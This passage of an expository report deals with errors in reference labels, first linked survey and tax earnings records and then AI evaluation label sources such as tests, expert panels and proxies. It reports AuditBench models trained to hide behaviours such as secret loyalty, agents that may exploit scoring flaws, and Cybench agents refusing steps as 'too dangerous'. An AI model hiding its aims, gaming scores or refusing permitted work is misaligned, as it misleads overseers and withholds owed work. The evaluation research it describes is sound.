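To estimate the model, Kapteyn and Ypma assumed that when a survey answer and a record almost coincide, both are correct. These pairs show how true earnings are distributed. Among the remaining pairs, slight differences suggest reporting error, while values that seem unrelated suggest a wrong link. Kapteyn and Ypma estimated the proportion of each kind and the sizes of the errors by choosing the values that make the data most probable. When they fitted the model to data on Swedes aged 50 and over, the mean reversion found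 by earlier studies "largely goes away".

British data show that a small share of wrong links can look like strong mean reversion. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2021), in *Reconciling Reports*, linked the survey answers of 5,971 employees to tax returns filed by their employers. People whose recorded earnings were 10% higher reported only about 7.9% more, which looks like strong mean reversion. They then fitted an extended model in which correctly linked records can also contain errors, such as a figure the employer mistyped or a cash job it left out. In their preferred version, the mean-reversion parameter ρ was 0.007, indistinguishable from zero, and about 3% of the links were wrong. The wrongly linked records had typical earnings of about £3,300 a year, against £18,200 for true earnings. Because these records are so far from the average, they strongly affect the slope. Even if all respondents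 told the truth and every other record were perfect, wrong links of this kind would reduce the 10% to about 8%.

The model's estimates depend on which pairs are assumed to be correct. Kapteyn and Ypma's tolerance treated 14.8% of their sample as correct. Jenkins and Rios-Avila (2020), in *Modelling Errors in Survey and Administrative Data on Employment Earnings*, varied that share in the UK data and found "some lack of robustness". Martin (2025), in *We Might Both Be Wrong*, repeated the exercise with 33,690 pairs of survey answers and German pension records. About 2% of the links were wrong, but some mean reversion remained. With most tolerances ρ was between −0.07 and −0.08, so someone who earned 10% more than average understated the difference by 7–8%. When Martin treated all pairs within €100 a month as correct, ρ fell almost to zero, and the estimated probability of the extra error ω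 rose from 18% to 64%. Wrong links therefore account for much of the earlier finding, but perhaps not for all of it in every country.

### A good record with a bad link

Bollinger, Jenkins and colleagues applied the extended model to Austria and the UK in *Errors in survey and administrative data on employment earnings* (2025). Reliability in the table is the squared correlation between log measured earnings and log true earnings, which equals the reliability ratio λ when error is classical.

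| | Austria | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong links | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Correctly linked records that contain an error | 43% | 32% |
| Survey answers that contain an error | 94% | 95% |
| Standard deviation of errors in correctly linked records | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Standard deviation of ordinary survey errors | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Reliability of linked tax records | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Reliability of survey answers | 0.80 | 0.82 |

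In both countries, the survey answers track true earnings better than the linked records do, even though nearly every answer is slightly wrong. The gap is wider in the Swedish data, at 0.69 for the survey and 0.47 for the register.

Employers' tax returns appear more reliable than people's memories once the wrong links are taken out of the calculation. The same estimates then imply a reliability of about 0.93 for the tax records in both countries, well above the survey's. The wrong links, about 3% of the total, cause most of the loss of reliability. An evaluator who checked only the quality of the tax returns would therefore choose the wrong source, but one who could repair the links might find that the tax records were the better source. Combining both sources can be more accurate than using either alone, but it requires a model of how each one errs.

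Some of these links may actually be correct. Nobody inspected them, and the model estimates how many are wrong from large disagreements. Austria links people by a national identifier and finds a record for 99% of them. The UK matches on name, postcode, sex and date of birth, and finds a record for 71% of the employees who consent. Bollinger and colleagues expected fewer wrong links in Austria, but the estimate was slightly higher there. People who consent to linkage in the UK may be unusually easy to match, or the model may be counting some correctly linked records with large errors as wrong links. Under the simpler model, which does not allow for errors in correctly linked records, the estimated share of wrong links rose to 6.4% in the UK and 4.2% in Austria.

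### Questions to ask of any record

The New York benefit records in Celhay and colleagues' study are more reliable than voter files or linked tax returns because of how each type of record was created.

| Record | Purpose | Checks | How researchers linked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York benefit payments | To pay households | Audits | Protected keys based on social security data |
| US voter files | To run elections | Updates that vary by state | Names, addresses, ages |
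| UK tax returns | To collect tax and social insurance | Employers can submit corrections | Name, postcode, sex, date of birth |
| German pension accounts | To calculate pensions | Plausibility checks, and workers' own corrections | Social security number |

A record can be excellent on one question and nearly useless on another, so an evaluator should first find out why it was made. An agency that pays a benefit has to record the amount, which is what a researcher studying the benefit wants to know. But a German pension account covers earnings only up to a ceiling, because earnings above it bring no extra pension. Organisations may also take little care over details that matter little to their work. *Estimating Error Rates in an Administrative Register and Survey Questions* cites a finding that US registers put 83.3% of Native Americans and 29.9% of Hispanics in the wrong racial category.

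The accuracy of a record also depends on who checked it and what they stood to lose from a mistake. German employers send earnings figures to the pension insurer, which checks them for plausibility. Workers receive a yearly statement, but they must supply payslips or similar proof to correct an error. Many have no need to do so until they claim a pension, so a mistake can go uncorrected for years. UK employers probably notice large errors but overlook small ones.

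Finally, the evaluator needs to know how records were matched to cases and how cases with no matching record were handled. Suppose a model reports security flaws in software, and an evaluator marks a report as correct if the project's history contains a matching fix. If the developers described the fix in different words, or have not yet fixed the flaw, the evaluator will mark a correct report as a false alarm. Looser matching would find some of the missed fixes, but it would also credit the model with fixes to unrelated flaws. These errors could offset each other, so that the number of confirmed reports is about right even though many individual labels are wrong.

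## Choosing a source of reference labels for an AI evaluation

Official records are only one source of reference labels. An evaluator can also run a program on the output, hide a fact for the system to find, ask experts, wait for the outcome, or rely on users or model judges. The last column of the table covers independence, because a label is less trustworthy if the tested system or its developer helped make it.

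| Source | What the label records | Cost | What it cannot cover | Typical error | Independent of the tested system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Whether every step follows from the axioms | Cheap to run, slow to set up | Anything nobody has stated formally | The formal statement differs from the intended one | Yes, unless the system wrote the statement |
| Programs and tests that run | Whether the output passed on the inputs tried | Cheap to run, moderate to write | Untried inputs, readability, design | Faulty work passes, or valid but unforeseen work fails | Yes, unless the system wrote the tests or trained on them |
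| Planted facts | What the evaluator hid or trained in | High at first, low to reuse | Problems nobody thought to plant | Planted cases are easier or stranger than natural ones | Yes, unless the developer did the planting |
| Records made for another purpose | What an organisation needed to write down | Low, apart from linking | Cases the organisation never handled | The record answers a slightly different question | Usually, though the system may have trained on them |
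| Expert judgement | An opinion formed under a written rubric | Hours of skilled time | Questions too hard for the time allowed | Misreading, shared bias, different values | Yes, if experts have no stake and do not know who made the output |
| Later outcomes | What happened, or a proxy such as citations | Low, but slow | Options nobody pursued | Luck and fashion | Only if nobody acted on the system's output |
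| Users or model judges | Approval, complaints, clicks or a verdict | Very low | Faults the user or judge cannot see | Pleasing answers get too much credit | Often not, since the system can influence users and a judge may be a related model |

### Proofs and tests

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. If a proof passes, the theorem is true as written, unless the checker has a bug or the author included an unproved assumption. Both problems are easy to look for. A second checker can examine the same proof, and according to Lean's news page, a public comparison of independent checkers called the Lean Kernel Arena opened in April 2026.

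It is harder to be sure that the theorem as written is the one mathematicians care about. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe adding a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. No one had proved the hypothesis, so they could not have adjusted the statement to suit a proof. An evaluator who lets the tested model translate the problem into Lean loses that protection, because the model may state and prove something weaker than the evaluator meant.

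Most tasks have no formal statement, but some have tests. Anthropic cites such tests as a reason for letting AI agents work on specific alignment failures. The agents try fixes on a model, and an objective benchmark shows whether each fix works, whereas a person might miss an error. But the agents refine their fixes against those benchmarks over many rounds, which gives them many chances to exploit a flaw in the scoring.

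Even with correct labels, the score depends on how the evaluator runs the system. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar game-like environments, and a program checks whether the player has completed each level. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in a setup where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its reasoning between requests. The second run also cost less, at $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the first.

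### Facts the evaluator plants

In a capture-the-flag task, an agent must solve a security problem to find a hidden string of text, the flag. An agent that submits the right flag has almost certainly found it, so a pass is strong evidence of ability. A failure is weaker evidence, because the label correctly records that the agent did not submit the flag but does not show whether it was unable or unwilling to find it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, ran 40 such tasks from the benchmark Cybench ten times each. The scores were unexpectedly low, and when the researchers read the logs they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found only some of these refusals, because the models phrased them in many ways.

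An evaluator can also create a reference label by training a known behaviour into a model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 language models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it when asked. An investigator agent then tries to discover the behaviour. Ordinary models have no such label because nobody knows their hidden aims.

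The investigator's success rate depends heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Behaviours taught through synthetic documents were easier to find than those taught through demonstrations, and more training against confession made both harder to find. An auditing method's success rate therefore applies only to the planting method tested, and it is unclear which planting method best reproduces a harmful aim that arises by accident. The label is also based on what the trainers intended. If the training failed, an auditor who correctly finds nothing is marked wrong, and so is an auditor who finds a real fault that nobody planted. An evaluator should confirm that each model shows its planted behaviour, and include some models without one to count false alarms.

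### Records and outcomes as proxies for research quality

Evaluators cannot build a known answer into a question such as which research idea is best, so several benchmarks use records or later outcomes as labels. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,099 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, back into research proposals. Models judge whether each proposal is methodologically sound, and the reference labels are the conference reviewers' soundness scores. Collecting these labels took little extra work because the reviewers had already scored the papers. But the reviewers had read a finished paper with its results, while the models get only the proposal, so a good plan that was carried out badly may have a low label. Ho and colleagues audited the proposals against the papers, which can catch mistakes in the reconstruction but does not remove this difference.

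Citations are another easily collected proxy. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning by the citations they gained per month over 15 months, and compares a model's ranking with that one. The papers came from a search that required at least 20 citations, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognise papers that will be ignored.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) takes its reference labels from the papers that researchers went on to publish. Models read literature frozen at 2025 and write proposals, which the benchmark compares with 2026 papers from the same research communities. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models covered the communities' topics and methods well but rarely arrived at the concrete approaches that researchers took. This measure cannot distinguish a brilliant idea that nobody pursued from a bad one. In a blinded expert review that addressed this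 problem, proposals that matched no human paper did worst. This makes it less likely that they were brilliant ideas researchers had overlooked, although the reviewers were judging expected success and may share their community's blind spots.

### Setting up an expert panel

Experts can judge many things that no program or record covers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual work from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, though two of them lead its index of AI capabilities. An employer's standard for accepting work is a demanding but meaningful criterion.

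Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had the harder task of labeling the quality of AI safety research before anyone had carried it out. They recruited ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each set of three alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Each researcher spent about 30 minutes per question, so the labels took around 90 hours of skilled work, or about one hour for each of the 92 comparisons in the finished benchmark.

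The written criterion deserves as much attention as the choice of experts. In TASTE's rubric, a 5, the top score, means a proposal is comparable to one from a full-time safety researcher, and a 1 means it is comparable to a typical language model's output, so the standard for a 1 will rise as models improve. The rubric also includes an instruction not to focus on how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. Such exclusions need to be in writing because a sensible person might assume the opposite. Dell and Rambachan point out that AI can easily draft many rubrics for the same concept, each with a slightly different boundary. Evaluators can quickly see how the choice between two drafts affects the labels by applying both to the same twenty cases and looking at where the results differ.

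Blinding means withholding information that could influence a judgement, such as which company's model wrote an answer, and it applies to the models being evaluated as well as to human judges. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, built pairs of good and bad designs, books and other items. Before they randomised the order, a model could have scored about 92% by always choosing the same side (a position skew of 0.916). They also removed clues from the file names. They used only experts for the reference labels, although measures of user engagement were available.

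### Discussion, confidence and the number of raters

When two researchers agree on a label after discussing it, their opinions are no longer independent. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the discussion. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
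|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues credit discussion and confidence together for the rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, but their table suggests that confidence accounts for more of it. Across all judgements, agreement was slightly lower after discussion than before. It rose only among strongly confident judgements, by nine points, and chance could explain that rise because there were only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after. Keeping only the strongly confident judgements also discarded more than four fifths of the comparisons, and the remaining labels are more reliable partly because they concern easier choices.

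The final benchmark is even more selective. Each reference label comes from one researcher who was strongly confident after discussion and who scored the two proposals at least two points apart out of five. To estimate how well other experts would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from the other pair of researchers and checked which was higher. The result matched the label 77% of the time. In a summary of the study, they also report an 83% match on the 50 of the 92 comparisons where a single outside researcher had scored both proposals.

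Agreement can be converted into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose that one proposal really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability a. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

| Agreement between two experts | Accuracy of one expert | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 68% |
| 68% | 80% | 90% |
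| 77% | 87% | 95% |
| 83% | 91% | 98% |

If two experts agree only 53% of the time, adding a third barely helps. A majority of five would be right 72% of the time, which is less often than a single expert from a pair that agrees 68% of the time. Money is better spent first on a clearer criterion or more time per case, and then on more raters. These accuracy estimates are too high if the experts share a bias, because they will agree on wrong answers.

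A minimum level of agreement also needs a precise definition. Wu and colleagues require at least three experts and at least 60% agreement. If 60% means the share of experts in the majority, a panel of three choosing between two options always passes, because at least two of them must agree. If it means the share of pairs of experts who agree, a panel of three must be unanimous, because a two-to-one split leaves only one of the three pairs in agreement.

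When experts still disagree, someone has to adjudicate by choosing a final label or dropping the case. The evaluator should keep the original scores and the reasons for the decision. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the panel corrected a mistake or one expert gave in.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used a language model to classify why researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Confusing text or an ambiguous question explained another 11%. These are mistakes or faults in the materials, and an evaluator can fix them. In 23% of cases the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would generalise. One of them is probably wrong, but only an experiment could show which. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty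 and practicality differently, and there may be no right answer unless the criterion sets the weights. The remaining 19% had other causes.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a statistical framework for separating such causes. It divides the error in a label that person i gives to item j on occasion t into three parts:

error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

Here βⱼ is the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ is the person's lasting tendency to make mistakes, and σᵢⱼₜ is temporary noise, such as the effect of tiredness. This version assumes one correct answer, μⱼ, for everyone. When people may reasonably interpret an item differently, the framework gives each person their own correct answer, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is a stable difference in interpretation. The parts combine into a value on a hidden scale, and a standard statistical formula converts that value into the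 probability of a correct label.

Chew and colleagues applied the framework to VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs. For each pair, four people said whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote down why. Two months later they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without being told whose they were. A label can therefore count as an error either because it departs from the consensus or because the person who gave it later rejected it. The table shows the study's estimates converted to probabilities, first for a typical label and then for one where a single factor is one standard deviation worse than average.

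| | Departs from the consensus | Later rejected by the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Typical label | 18% | 7% |
| Harder item | 32% | 8% |
| More error-prone person | 23% | 21% |
| Worse round of labelling | 22% | Not estimated |

Whether a label departs from the consensus depends mostly on the item, but whether people later reject their own label depends heavily on the person and very little on the item. The odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high on ambiguous items, yet people were somewhat less likely to reject their own labels on them. This is the pattern we would expect from legitimate disagreement, in which people differ from each other but stand by their own labels. The ninefold figure is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the pattern of labels. The estimates of how much people differ are rough because there were only four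 people.

Chew and colleagues propose having labellers accept or reject each other's labels to help decide whether a task has one right answer or several. A statistical model then estimates how much of the variation in acceptance comes from the items, the people who gave the labels, the people who judged them, and particular pairs of people. If most of it comes from the items, the labellers are probably measuring the same thing and a majority label is reasonable. If most of it comes from certain people or pairs, the evaluator should keep the different views and report a score for each. The test can't detect a mistake that all the labellers share, and one careless labeller can look like someone with a different view.

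### What a score means when the label is contested

The models that Baig and colleagues tested matched TASTE's labels 41% to 60% of the time, with Fable 5 scoring highest. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way because the test had only 92 comparisons. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Even a model that always chose the better proposal could score well below 100% on TASTE. If experts agree 77% of the time because each is right 87% of the time, that model would score only 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time. But if the experts disagree because their values differ, there is no better proposal to choose, and the score measures only how well the model predicts a particular group's preferences. TASTE probably contains both kinds of disagreement, so a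 model that scored above 77% might have better judgement than the experts, or it might just have learned their habits.

A model can also score very low because it is using a different criterion from the one behind the labels. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, and 60% overall. If both figures come from the same runs, it matched only about 4 of 18 labels when the proposals answered the same question, while guessing would have matched 9. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question better, which the rubric had told the researchers not to focus on. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on those 18 comparisons. The models had scored low there more because they didn't follow the rubric than because they couldn't judge research.

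The comparison with humans in *TASTE* also has limits. A reader on LessWrong objected that the researchers had been able to talk to each other and the models had not. A co-author agreed it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers did after a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and questioned whether anyone could form a considered opinion in that time.

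### A decision procedure

The cheapest trustworthy label usually comes from combining sources, each for the part of the criterion it can cover.

1. Write down the decision that the score will inform and what counts as a correct output.
2. Use a proof checker or tests for everything a program can decide.
3. Plant known cases where faults are rare or hidden.
4. Look for records or future outcomes that cover what remains, and list the cases that will never have one.
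5. Give about twenty of the remaining cases to two experts who do not confer. If they agree little more often than chance, rewrite the criterion or allow more time before buying more labels.
6. Use model judges and user reports to extend the labels to more cases, and check them against the better source on a random sample.

### Code that must run

Suppose a company wants to know whether an agent can repair its payroll software. After a correct repair, the software pays every employee the right amount and nothing else breaks. Tests can check most of that. Somebody who did not build the agent should write the tests from the payroll rules before seeing any repairs, and the agent should not have access to the tests. A formal proof would cover every possible input, but translating all the payroll rules into a formal specification would be slow, so a proof may be worth doing only for the routine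 that calculates tax.

The company can plant faults in working code to create as many cases as it wants, but it should also include real faults from its own history because planted ones may be simpler. Tests can pass code that maintainers would reject, so two engineers should also review a random sample of successful repairs without knowing which agent wrote them. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading the logs of runs that hit a limit or a tool error, and of successes that took suspiciously few steps. The setup may have held back a capable agent in the failed runs, and the agent may have taken a shortcut in the short ones. If the company compares two agents, it should decide in advance what memory and budget each one gets.

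### Research advice whose quality shows only later

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model can give good advice about which of two safety experiments to run first. No test can settle that. The laboratory could plant a known flaw, such as a missing control group, in some proposals and see whether the model notices, but spotting flaws is only part of giving good advice.

The best label is the result of running both experiments in a pair. The laboratory has the resources to do this for a few pairs, which it should choose at random. It should record the model's advice beforehand and keep it from the people doing the work, who might otherwise try harder on the experiment the model recommended. Past experiments would provide labels immediately, but the model's training data may include their results, so only those published after that data ends are safe to use.

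Until the results arrive, the laboratory needs an expert panel. Baig and colleagues recommend matching researchers to proposals in their narrower areas of expertise. The researchers should score the proposals alone before discussing them, and note whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters. For now, the laboratory can report how often the model agrees with the panel, but it should not present that figure as a measure of the advice's quality. Once the experiments are finished, it can check both the panel's and the model's predictions against the results. If the model was right where the panel was wrong, its earlier score was too low.

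## Checking that the label records what the evaluation is about

A label can be free of mistakes and still record the wrong thing, as when a panel's opinion is used to measure the quality of research advice. To detect this, the evaluator has to compare the label with what the evaluation is meant to measure.

### When a proxy distorts a comparison

Let Y be the wanted quantity for one case, L the label, and G the gap between them, so that

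L = Y + G.

When an evaluator compares two groups, A and B, the difference in their average labels is

L̄(A) − L̄(B) = [Ȳ(A) − Ȳ(B)] + [Ḡ(A) − Ḡ(B)].

If the average gap is the same in both groups, the last term is zero, and the comparison is right even if every label is far too low. Proxy bias arises when the gap varies with something the evaluation compares, such as a patient's race, the system under test, or whether a person had help from AI. The difference in gaps then looks like a real difference, and collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove it.

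Surveys and official records can give different estimates of a programme's effect, even in a randomised experiment. Barnow and Greenberg (2015) reviewed social experiments that randomly assigned people to a programme, such as job training, or to a control group. The estimated effect on earnings depended on whether the data came from surveys or records, and surveys usually gave the larger effect. Random assignment makes the groups alike before the programme starts, but the gap between survey and recorded earnings can still differ between the groups afterwards. Suppose the records omit self-employment. The control group earns $10,000 a year, including $1,000 from self-employment, and the trained group earns $12,000, including $2,000 from self-employment. Training raised earnings by $2,000, but the records show $9,000 and $10,000, an effect of only $1,000. If the records had missed $1,000 in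 each group, they would have shown the correct effect even though both totals were too low.

### Health costs as a label for health needs

Some US hospitals and insurers offer chronically ill patients specially trained nurses and extra appointments. Past spending is commonly used to decide who needs this help, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used algorithm with access to its inputs, its predictions and the quantity it was built to predict. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. Patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for consideration, and doctors reviewed those above the 55th percentile.

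Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, according to figures reprinted in Autor's (2025) lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, with higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*.

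The two findings are consistent because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and a perfect prediction of costs would reproduce that gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' behaviour. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

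Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients on either side were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They tested the effect of a better label separately, by training three new algorithms in the same way to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group (the top 3%) when the label was total costs and 26.7% when it was chronic conditions. Switching to chronic conditions made the algorithm somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, and the group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%.

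Cost was an understandable choice, since the programmes are partly meant to save money. But they do so by preventing emergencies, while increasing spending on primary care, so even a hospital that cares only about money would do better to predict avoidable costs. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for how sick a patient is. A doctor has to diagnose a condition before it appears in the data, so if Black patients see doctors less, the count may understate how much sicker they are.

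*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label. A check that pools all patients probably would, because sick people generally cost more. The problem appears only when someone compares costs with illness within each racial group. Comparing by group may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* used the same case to test AEquity, which compares candidate labels by how learnable they are for each group. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, was enough to identify the least biased of the three labels.

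A more accurate prediction of a proxy can be a worse prediction of the quantity it stands in for. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) gives the example of algorithms that predict arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Offences there are more likely to lead to an arrest, so that person has probably committed fewer of them. An algorithm that uses neighbourhood as a feature will correctly predict more future arrests for that person, and so overestimate their risk of future crime. The paper proves that, for a feature with a linear effect on the prediction, leaving it out improves the prediction of the wanted quantity if, given the other features, it is correlated with the proxy and the wanted quantity in opposite directions. If the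 proxy differs from the wanted quantity only by independent random noise, extra information generally helps. A model judge trained to imitate a proxy could have the same problem, agreeing more with the proxy as its judgement gets worse.

### Code that passes its tests

Benchmarks for coding agents usually count a task as solved if the agent's code passes a set of tests, but what matters for a software project is whether its maintainers would accept the code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes an early comparison of the two measures in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none were ready to be accepted. The four that had passed all included too few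 tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. The researchers estimated that repairing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours. The sample is tiny, and the reviewers did not maintain either project.

METR (2026) ran a larger study with real maintainers, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, assuming that maintainers reject good AI code about as often as good human code.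 Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests counted as rejected. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 24 percentage points below their test scores, or 35 points without the adjustment.

Maintainers rejected some changes for untidy code, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the issue. The tests therefore missed faults they were supposed to catch, as well as problems they were not designed to detect. They seldom failed valid changes. When maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues, though METR had not chosen these changes at random. The models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after feedback, so the study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Newer models may do better, since the most recent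 one in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The gap was 18 points in the scikit-learn project and 43 in pytest, and it also varied by model. If it were the same everywhere, test scores would still be good for comparisons. The table uses METR's estimates of each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
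|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when tests supply the label and ties for last when maintainers do. METR found its code quality much weaker than that of the Anthropic models. The horizons are rough estimates because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths, so the exact order may be due to chance. Still, a label whose error differs between systems can rank them wrongly. METR also found that maintainer acceptance rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores across successive models, but that result depended on which models were included.

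The obvious remedy is to use the maintainers' standard as the label. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, built this way. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the criteria for a mergeable solution, spending over 40 hours on each task. Tests check some of the criteria and a language model judges others. In one task, the agent must send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the output could detect the difference. The solution fails the maintainer's criteria because a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest.

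The choice of label has a large effect on the scores. FrontierCode grades solutions with hidden tests and maintainers' criteria, and a solution that breaks any essential criterion scores zero, however many tests it passes. In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a revised version that keeps both the tests and the criteria. The criteria still reflect particular maintainers' taste, and a model judge applies some of them.

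Whether a code change was merged can also be a proxy. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster, and reports that reviewers asked for a speed measurement in only 3% of cases and that 61% of rejections came without a reason. Only one change in nine included a performance test, and including one had no detectable association with being merged. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent makes software faster should therefore time the program before and after the change. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write them to check one particular change, so they may reject other valid solutions. Evaluators should therefore audit labels based on such tests.

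### AI help with knee X-rays

The gap can also change when people receive help from AI. For *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did the task both with and without an AI assistant, at least 28 days apart, and about half started with the assistant. The researchers had trained the assistant on labels from the same public repository that supplied the X-rays. They chose images on which it agreed with 35 of the 50 repository labels, so that the students would get both good and bad advice.

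A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the original labels, and discussed the cases they disagreed on. They graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, between healthy and diseased, whereas the repository labels had treated all 50 as clear cases. Baltay and colleagues scored the same student decisions against both standards.

| Reference labels | Images scored | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
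|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | 50 | 60.4% | 65.3% |
| Panel | 27 clear cases | 78.4% | 80.8% |

The first gain is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002), but the second could be (p = 0.178 in the main analysis). The students' changes of mind suggest an explanation for this difference other than a false benefit created by the repository mislabelling the images. In the sessions with AI, students gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the advice, so the researchers could count how often it corrected a wrong answer or led students to abandon a right one.

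| Reference labels and images | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository, all 50 | 184 | 59 | 4.9 points |
| Repository, 23 doubtful cases | 116 | 26 | 7.7 points |
| Repository, 27 clear cases | 68 | 33 | 2.5 points |
| Panel, 27 clear cases | 61 | 40 | 1.5 points |

Leaving out the doubtful images reduced the gain from 4.9 to 2.5 points, and relabelling the rest reduced it further to 1.5. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from X-rays that the panel could not classify. On those images, the assistant moved students towards the repository's answer, which the scoring counted as correct. Agreement with the label (L) rose with AI help, but nobody knows whether the diagnoses (Y) improved. When Baltay and colleagues counted all 23 doubtful images as healthy, the benefit nearly vanished, and when they counted them all as diseased, it was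 small and could have been due to chance.

The panel is not clearly a better standard than the repository. Before discussion, its members' agreement on the full scale had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. They also tended to give higher grades than the repository, perhaps because they used the scale differently. Under the panel's labels, two secondary tests still found a small gain from AI help that chance would not easily explain. The average of the students' accuracy on diseased and on healthy knees rose from 76.4% to 81.0%, almost as much as under the repository labels, although only six of the clear cases were healthy. Still, the study shows that a conclusion about AI help can depend on how evaluators handle cases without a clear answer.

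### A test for proxy bias

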